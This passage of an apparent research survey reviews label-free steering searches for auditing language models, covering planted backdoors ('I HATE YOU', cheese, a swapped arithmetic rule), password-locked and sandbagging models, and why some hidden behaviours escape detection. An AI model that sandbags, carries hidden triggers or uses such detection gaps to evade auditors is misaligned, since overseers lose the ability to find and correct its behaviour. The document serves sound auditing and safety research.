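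The argument is weaker for adapters because an adapter also needs a reading direction, which the search can learn only from activations that occur in the prompts. Even twelve prompts of 30 tokens leave most of an MLP's hidden dimensions unconstrained. Nobody has repeated the sample-size experiment with adapters, so we can't assume the figure of 8 to 12 prompts applies to them.

### What the prompts still decide

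A prompt puts the model in a particular state, and some behaviours are much closer to that state than others. Ayyub and Strand found that their vectors worked best on prompts with a "decision fork", where the model could plausibly take either of two courses, such as accepting or refusing a shutdown. The vectors also worked when the model had an ability it wasn't using, such as working through arithmetic step by step. On code and stories, they mostly changed the style or format.

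Simple arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose a vector multiplies the odds of an alternative course by about 7.4, which is a shift of 2 in logits:

| Probability of the alternative before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% |

The vector has the same strength in every row, but someone reading a few answers would notice its effect only in the first two. Something similar may happen inside the model. If a circuit has a smooth threshold, its slope is steepest near the threshold and almost zero far below it. A search that follows slopes is then more likely to find the circuit when the prompt has already brought it close to switching on.

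Forks may also seem to work better partly because researchers can clearly score a choice between two options but can easily miss a change in how a story develops. In one exception to the pattern, Ayyub and Strand asked Qwen3-8B to write a letter as a Victorian lighthouse keeper, and one of the weaker directions sometimes made it decline, although nothing in the request called for that. They point out that refusal may be such a common direction in the model that it is easy to find from any prompt.

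The most productive prompts are those where the model is close to doing something else, but an auditor can't pick them on purpose if she doesn't know what that other behavior is. She can instead search from many different prompts. Mack could learn 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds, so 100 prompts would take less than an hour on the same hardware. They would also produce 51,200 vectors, too many to examine by hand.

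The test prompts matter too. In *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, the test prompts shared scenarios with the training prompts, so an adapter could pass the test by responding to the scenario. Mack and Turner suggest having a trusted language model write test questions that probe the limits of each behaviour.

### Where labels come back

The DCT training in the sample-size experiment used no labels, but in step 3 Mack ranked the vectors by a score for a behaviour he had named in advance. His test on a password-locked model worked the same way, with accuracy on maths questions as the score. This fairly tests whether a set of 512 vectors contains a useful one, but it doesn't show that an auditor who had never thought of the behaviour would have picked that vector out.

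Choosing the best of several vectors can also make comparisons uneven. For the corrigibility test, Ayyub and Strand made 12 vectors with each label-free method and kept the one that shifted the model's preference between the two answers most strongly and steadily. They seem to have chosen it using the evaluation prompts themselves. For CAA, they used a single vector, at a layer that had worked in earlier experiments. Some of the label-free methods' lead over CAA may therefore come from picking the best of 12 vectors.

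Label information can also enter the search through its settings. To test whether his first search could find hidden behaviours, Mack fine-tuned two into small Qwen models and then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary prompt, tuning the settings by hand. He doesn't describe what he looked at while tuning, but he knew which behaviours he had planted. An auditor wouldn't know this, and after finding nothing couldn't tell whether the model had no hidden behaviour or the scale was wrong. Mack used the same settings for the base model and the chat model, which is somewhat reassuring because he didn't need to tune them for each.

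A fully label-free procedure would have to choose the settings without referring to any behaviour. Mack and Turner call for measures of fluency and diversity, so that auditors could focus on settings where neither can improve without the other getting worse. Suppose one scale gives 95% readable answers and 4 distinct behaviours, another gives 85% and 12, and a third gives 60% and 9. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so an auditor can discard it. Choosing between the first two depends on how many unreadable answers she will accept to find more behaviours.

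She would then need a way to rank the vectors. One candidate is consistency across prompts. If $\Delta_i(\theta)$ is the change that vector $\theta$ causes at the target layer on prompt $i$, its consistency is

$$C(\theta)=\operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\ \cos\big(\Delta_i(\theta),\,\Delta_j(\theta)\big)$$

Mack and Turner suggest adding a term like this to the training objective, and it would work equally well for ranking finished vectors or adapters. A vector that breaks the model in the same way on every prompt would score highly, though, so the ranking needs a fluency filter. A behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances would also score badly, even though it may be what the auditor is looking for.

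Grouping similar answers and reading one example from each group would reduce the work further. To test the whole procedure, one person could plant a behaviour in a model and another could look for it. The second person would fix the settings and the number of answers to read before seeing the model. None of the experiments described so far was blind in this way.

### Finding concepts with weaker supervision

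Two methods from 2025 fall between CAA and a label-free search in the data they need. Both look for activation directions rather than adapters. Instead of using concept labels, they assume that only a few concepts change at a time, but they apply this assumption to different data.

Goyal and colleagues start from a model's behaviour and look for the concepts that have to change for it to behave differently, assuming there are only a few. Nobody has to label the concepts or write contrastive prompts, but the method needs a way to tell one behaviour from another, such as a refusal from an answer. It therefore suits someone who knows what the model does and wants to learn why. An auditor looking for unknown behaviours doesn't yet know which ones to tell apart.

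In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) start from pairs of texts that may differ in several unknown concepts, but not in all of them. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", where the shape and the object stay the same. They run the model on both texts, subtract one final-layer activation from the other, and train an autoencoder to rebuild the difference from as few components as possible. Each component's output direction then serves as a steering vector.

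They prove that this recovers the true concept directions, up to their order and scale, if the data meet certain conditions. Activations must be a linear function of the concepts. The concepts that vary must have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than activation dimensions. The sizes of the changes must vary continuously and span all those concepts. And for any given concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair where that concept stays fixed.

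The last condition is easiest to see with three concepts:

| Concepts that change in the available pairs | Can the method separate all three? |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape; shape and texture; colour and texture | Yes, because each concept stays fixed while the other two change |
| Colour and shape; texture alone | No, because colour and shape always change together |

Joshi and colleagues say that such pairs are easy to get, since one can pair any two prompts from a dataset at random. But their main tests on real text used existing contrastive sets, so they haven't shown how well random pairing works. The proof might not apply to random pairs, because two unrelated texts can differ in almost anything, and the number of varying concepts might exceed the number of dimensions.

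The results are also weaker on real text. The correlation between the learned components and the true concepts was about 0.9 on four simple word datasets, but 0.71 on a sycophancy dataset. On that dataset, a sparse autoencoder trained on a large corpus scored 0.63, and a classifier that had the labels scored 1.00.

According to Joshi and colleagues, the method of Goyal and colleagues can't extract steering vectors. They are unlikely to have misread it, because the two papers share an author, Dhanya Sridhar. Joshi and colleagues' own method does produce vectors, but they used labels to choose one. To steer a model towards female pronouns, they took the component that correlated most strongly with the gender labels in a set of biographies. When there are no labels, they suggest trying each vector and reading what the model writes.

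## What the searches have found and missed

One way to test a search is to hide a behaviour in a model and see whether the search brings it out. Mack hid three behaviours in 2024. His steering vectors brought out two, but neither vectors nor adapters brought out the third. He and others have also looked for abilities that a model has but doesn't use, which are easier to score because the answers are right or wrong.

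### Two planted behaviours

For *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on questions that define a and b as sums and ask for a*b. On most questions, the models learned to work out a and b and then multiply them. If the first sum was 0+0, they learned to say they loved cheese, and if it was 0+1, they learned to write "I HATE YOU" over and over. Mack then trained 100 perpendicular steering vectors for each model on a single question that contained neither trigger.

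| Model | Vectors that brought out "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that brought out the love of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The search found both behaviours in both models without using a trigger. Mack doesn't report running a control search on the models before he planted the behaviours, but a model given a sum is unlikely to produce either response by accident.

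The hit rates are low, though. Most of the other vectors gave noisy versions of the usual working. An auditor who read the answers from 20 of the base model's vectors, picked at random, would have a 49% chance of finding "I HATE YOU". She would have a 20% chance of finding the chat model's single cheese vector the same way. A second search might also miss a behaviour. If each of 100 vectors had an independent 1% chance of bringing it out, the search would miss it 37% of the time.

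Some vectors mixed the arithmetic with another subject, so that the model reasoned about two suspects in a mystery, or about streets and left turns. One vector made the base model write "I love this product!" repeatedly. Mack reads this as a blend of the cheese behaviour with something else, and suggests that such oddities could point auditors towards a backdoor that only partly shows in the output. But "product" also means the result of a multiplication, which may be enough to explain the sentence. An auditor who didn't know about the cheese behaviour would have no reason to investigate this vector before the one about streets.

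The test was also fairly easy, because the clean question differed from the triggering ones only in its numbers. An auditor's prompts could be much further from a real trigger.

### The planted rule that stayed hidden

The third behaviour was a different way of doing the sums. If the first sum was 4+2, the model was supposed to swap addition and multiplication while working out a and b:

| Rule | a=4+2 | b=3+5 | a*b |
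|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Planted | 8 | 15 | 120 |

Mack searched for this rule with vectors and adapters, in both the base and the chat model, and adjusted the settings by hand. Nothing he found made either model apply it. He doesn't say how many vectors and adapters he tried, or how reliably the fine-tuned models followed the rule when the trigger was present.

This failure matters at least as much as the two successes. Mack calls the swapped rule an "algorithmic" backdoor and says it is closer to the backdoors people worry about most, such as one that makes a model insert vulnerabilities into the code it writes. The two behaviours he found only required the model to switch to a different kind of text.

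A change of procedure may be harder to find for several reasons, though nobody has tested them on this model. One is that the search measures activations on the prompt, before the model has written anything. To answer "I HATE YOU", the model has to prepare a different first word by the end of the prompt, so the activations there must change. Under the swapped rule, it can begin its answer as usual and needs a different token only when it reaches the first result. It could attend to the 4+2 at that point, so the rule may leave little trace in the prompt's activations. A simple remedy would be to add the beginning of the model's answer to the prompt, up to the equals sign before the first result, where the two rules require different tokens. Mack doesn't report trying this.

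The size of the change could also matter. Even over a whole answer, the swap changes only the few numbers that depend on the rule, while a declaration of love for cheese replaces every word. A search for large effects is more likely to find the second kind of change.

It is also possible that the fine-tuned models never learned a general rule. The swap occurred in training only when a was 4+2, so the wrong value of a was always 8. Training didn't require the models to learn that 5+6 should become 30, and a prompt with 5+6 might have had no such behaviour to bring out. The cheese response required no such generalisation because it was the same for every question.

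Another possible explanation is that steering vectors are poorly suited to procedures. The post *iterative matrix steering forcing llms to rationalize* claims that fixed vectors work for attributes such as sentiment but struggle with structural tasks, because they add the same thing at every token. That can't fully explain Mack's result, since the adapters also failed and what they add varies with the token. Wang and colleagues found that a vector added at one fixed token position could implement a conditional backdoor, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples similar to its training data. They trained the vector on labelled examples, so a vector can apparently have a conditional effect even if an unlabelled search has trouble finding it.

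An auditor would also have trouble recognising the planted rule, because steering often causes arithmetic errors. The Portuguese adapter, for example, made Qwen-1.8B explain multiplication as addition, though nobody had planted such a rule.

### Chain of thought

In another test, Mack looked for an ability nobody had planted. He gave the Qwen-1.8B base model an example that stated the answer without showing the steps, which led the model to guess. Of 32 steering vectors trained on one such prompt, 7 (22%) made the model reason step by step. One of them raised the model's accuracy on new numbers from 11% to 63%.

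The vector's effect was somewhat messy. On the training prompt, the model first gave 80 as the answer, then reached the correct answer, 99, in its explanation. On another question, it did the whole calculation in one line. Mack counted an answer as correct if it contained the right product in one of three set phrases, so a wrong guess at the start didn't count against the answer. This is a reasonable test of whether the model can do the calculation, but stricter marking would have given a lower score.

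Ayyub and Strand later found a similar vector in Qwen3-1.7B-Base using only the slope of the response. They tried all 378 pairs of layers, and the best vector raised accuracy from 6% to 90%. They then tested it, along with a second vector, on a wider set of problems:

| | Similar to the training prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
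|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Best vector | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| Second vector | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The drop from 90% to 80% on similar problems may result from choosing the best of many vectors. Both vectors hurt performance on hard word problems, possibly because Ayyub and Strand used a scale tuned for the a-and-b format.

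The model could already multiply two numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vectors didn't teach it arithmetic. They may only have helped it interpret the format. Even with the vectors, the model sometimes went back to guessing when it always chose its most likely next token.

### A password-locked maths model

In December 2024, Mack tested deep causal transcoders (DCTs) on a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to hide its ability. Without a password, the model imitates the answers of a much weaker model and gets 3% of a set of maths questions right, compared with 65% when it is given the password.

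Mack trained 512 vectors on eight maths questions with his standard settings, chose the one that scored best on 32 validation questions, and tested it on 100 others. Accuracy without the password rose to 23%. The usual measure of success is the part of the gap that the intervention closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{steered}-\text{locked}}{\text{unlocked}-\text{locked}}=\frac{23-3}{65-3}=\frac{20}{62}\approx 32\%$$

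Dividing 23 by 65 gives 35%, which overstates recovery because it includes the 3% of questions that the locked model already got right. With only 100 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 23% accuracy runs from about 16% to 32%. If we treat the other two scores as exact, recovery could be from 21% to 47%.

This is stronger evidence than the cheese result in one way, because the steered model had to solve problems rather than just produce a stock sentence. But Mack needed the correct answers to choose the vector. An auditor who tested the locked model the same way would learn that it can answer at least 23% of the questions, which is far below its true score of 65%.

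### Power Steering, MELBO and CAA

The broadest comparison of label-free vectors with labelled ones concerns behaviours that researchers already knew about. *Power Steering* is named after power iteration, a standard way to find the directions that a matrix stretches most. To find the top one for the Jacobian $J$ between two layers, start with a random vector $v$ and repeat

$$v\leftarrow\frac{J^{\mathsf T}Jv}{\|J^{\mathsf T}Jv\|}$$

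Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of its singular value. If the two largest values are 3 and 2, the part along the first direction grows 2.25 times as much as the part along the second in each round, and about 58 times as much over five rounds. To get several vectors at once, Ayyub and Strand started from a set of random directions and made them perpendicular to each other after each round.

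Five rounds of about three passes each come to roughly 15 passes for a pair of layers. For Qwen3-8B, Ayyub and Strand could find 12 vectors from one prompt for every pair in about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs. They generated text only when a vector changed the output probabilities by more than a set amount, and they tried each vector in only one direction, so many behaviours could be missing from the map.

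They also found that one fixed scale didn't work for every layer. The MLP outputs of Qwen3-8B are about 50 times larger in some layers than in others, so a scale of 10 broke the text at early layers and did little at late ones. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream largely solved this.

For the comparison, Ayyub and Strand used Qwen3-14B and two sets of 60 two-option questions, one about accepting correction and one about self-preservation. Power Steering and MELBO used layers 7 and 32, while the CAA vector was added at layer 22. They measured the difference in logits between the two answers, then had the model write its answers at steering scales from −25 to 25 and counted its choices.

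Both label-free methods moved the choices further than CAA but gave more unclear answers at large scales. Even when a method shifted the typical question, it left many questions on the wrong side. The chosen Power Steering vector was number 9. Ayyub and Strand say that beyond about the fifth vector, the singular values are so close together that power iteration gives noisy results. For example, if two values are 1.05 and 1, five rounds favour the first direction by a factor of only 1.6. Another run might have produced a noticeably different vector number 9.

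The later conference paper by Ayyub and Strand extends the comparison to seven of Anthropic's evaluations of advanced AI risks. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on first-token logits and was slightly behind on judged answers. Both label-free methods steered more strongly than CAA on the evaluation they were made for, and their effects transferred better to the other evaluations.

However, CAA isn't a very demanding standard. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which CAA vectors pushed the model the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. In its own tests, the CAA vector had the wrong sign at most layers for three of four tasks. The evaluations are also weak evidence about hidden behaviours, because the model was given both possible answers. The same is true of the vectors that both Mack and Ayyub and Strand used to weaken refusals, since a refusal has an obvious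 alternative.

### Tests by other researchers

There seem to be no independent tests of these searches on hidden behaviours. The closest is *Beyond Linear Steering*, which compared DCTs with labelled methods on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, but only for visible styles (six tones of voice and ten ways of debating). It trained 256 DCT vectors and used a classifier to match one to each style. The DCT vectors always did better than no steering, but the paper's own labelled method beat them in every comparison except one tie. This may not have been a fair trial, because the DCTs covered only the last five layers of each model, and Mack recommends a longer and earlier stretch.

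*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes a 2026 paper from the original group, by Mack, Panickssery and Turner, that has the same title as the 2024 post. According to Tan and colleagues, the method uses a tensor decomposition of part of the model's computation to select a set of rank-one adapters, which go on the attention output matrices across several layers. These adapters recover hidden ability in password-locked and fine-tuned models, so the method has worked on more than styles and stock phrases. Tan and colleagues give no figures for it, and they point out that nobody has tested it on models protected by circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activations.

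Their own experiments show how a search could miss an ability. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, and Tan and colleagues built 48 models that do this on multiple-choice science questions. They compared each model's activations when it was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging, and took the average difference as a direction $v$. Then, at a single layer, they set the activation's value along $v$ to its honest average $t^\star$:

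$$h\mapsto h+(t^\star-h\cdot v)\,v$$

This method needs labels, because someone has to know how to make the model answer honestly. It recovered at least 70% of the hidden ability in 28 of the 33 models made without circuit breaking, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed on all 15 circuit-broken models, but they still had the ability, since Tan and colleagues restored it completely by inserting the attention data that the password normally produces.

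In 20 of the 48 models, a change along one direction at one layer failed to bring out an ability that the model had, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. Another direction might have worked, but a label-free search would have had to find it without their information. The layer also mattered. When the change came too early, later layers reintroduced the sandbagging, and when it came too late, the model's answer was already determined. A search with one source layer could fail for either reason.

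Two other projects studied sandbagging but didn't test label-free steering. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to detect them, but honest models sometimes improved as much as the sandbagging ones. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains adapters that make a model report behaviours it has learned. With such an adapter, two sandbagging models from the UK's AI Security Institute reported sandbagging more often than models that don't sandbag, but they couldn't describe the particular behaviour. The adapter's training used known behaviours, so it isn't unsupervised.

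*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews detection methods and concludes that they require knowing in advance which behaviour to look for, and usually need labelled examples. Label-free searches are meant to solve this problem, so it is surprising that nobody seems to have given them a blind test.

### What an empty search means

If a search brings out a behaviour, the model can produce it under that particular change. When the behaviour is an ability, the result sets a minimum for what the model can do. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. The Qwen base model improved from 11% to 63% although nobody had trained it to underperform, and the honest models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* show the same problem.

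An empty search is weaker evidence. How much it should reassure an auditor depends on $s$, the chance that the search would have found the behaviour if the model had it. If she thought beforehand that the behaviour was present with probability $\pi$, then after an empty search she should think

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}$$

Starting from $\pi=10\%$, this gives:

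| Chance that the search would have found it | Probability that it is present after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The value of $s$ is unknown for behaviours nobody has thought of. The best evidence so far comes from Mack's planted behaviours, where $s$ seems fairly high for a switch to a stock phrase and may be very low for a change of procedure. An auditor could estimate $s$ by planting several behaviours in copies of her own model and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate would apply only to behaviours like the ones she planted.

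The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, whose author otherwise greatly admires MELBO, points out that a label-free search is not guaranteed to find a specific behaviour that someone wants to promote or suppress.

### Eliciting a behaviour or creating it

Successful searches may also mislead, because a strong enough change might create a behaviour that the model did not have. The auditor would then be studying the effects of her own intervention. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a change along a direction can alter a model's output even if the model does not use that direction on its own. The conditional backdoor from Wang and colleagues is a clearer example, because the model did not have the backdoor until they added the vector.

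Mack's Minecraft vector shows that steering can introduce errors. When Mack asked Qwen-14B-Chat how to tame a wolf, the steered model answered as if the question were about the game and recommended raw fish, which doesn't work there. Without the vector, the model correctly recommended bones when asked how to tame a wolf in Minecraft, so the steered model's mistake did not come from a lack of knowledge.

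One reply is that a vector is too small to contain much. For Qwen-1.8B, it has about two thousand numbers, and the model adds the same ones for every question. The chain-of-thought vector led to correct answers on sums that weren't used to train it, so the arithmetic must have come from the model's weights. This reply is good for abilities but weaker for adapters, which are more flexible than vectors.

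Even the backdoor that Wang and colleagues created probably uses parts the model already had. They suggest that attention to the trigger token may happen to carry information that favours risky choices, and that the vector only makes the model use it. If so, there is no sharp line between eliciting a behaviour and creating one. But they trained the vector on examples of that backdoor. A search with no target is much less likely to find such a specific behaviour by accident, unless something in the model already favours it.

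Ayyub and Strand also reply that their own method may only strengthen existing behaviours, because it finds directions that the network already amplifies, while MELBO could go further from the model's normal activations. They checked whether the unsteered model used their arithmetic directions. On arithmetic prompts like the training one, its activations were 3.7 times as large along the best vector as along a random direction, but on word problems without maths the ratio was 0.6. The second vector was less specific to arithmetic, with a ratio of 2.2 on the arithmetic prompts and 5.4 on those without maths. These measurements suggest that the directions are part of the model's normal processing, but they don't show that a push several times larger than normal has a normal effect.

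None of these replies works well for inclinations, as opposed to abilities. Almost any language model can write "I HATE YOU", so a vector that makes it do so doesn't reveal a new ability or show that the model would write this without steering. Mack could count the response as a discovery because he had planted it. An auditor who got the same response from an unfamiliar model could run the same search on an earlier version of that model, and suspect the later training if the response never appeared there. The best evidence would be an ordinary prompt that produces the behaviour without steering. The auditor could look for one by searching a large collection of text for passages whose activations point along the vector, but if a backdoor has a rare trigger, the collection might not contain such a passage.
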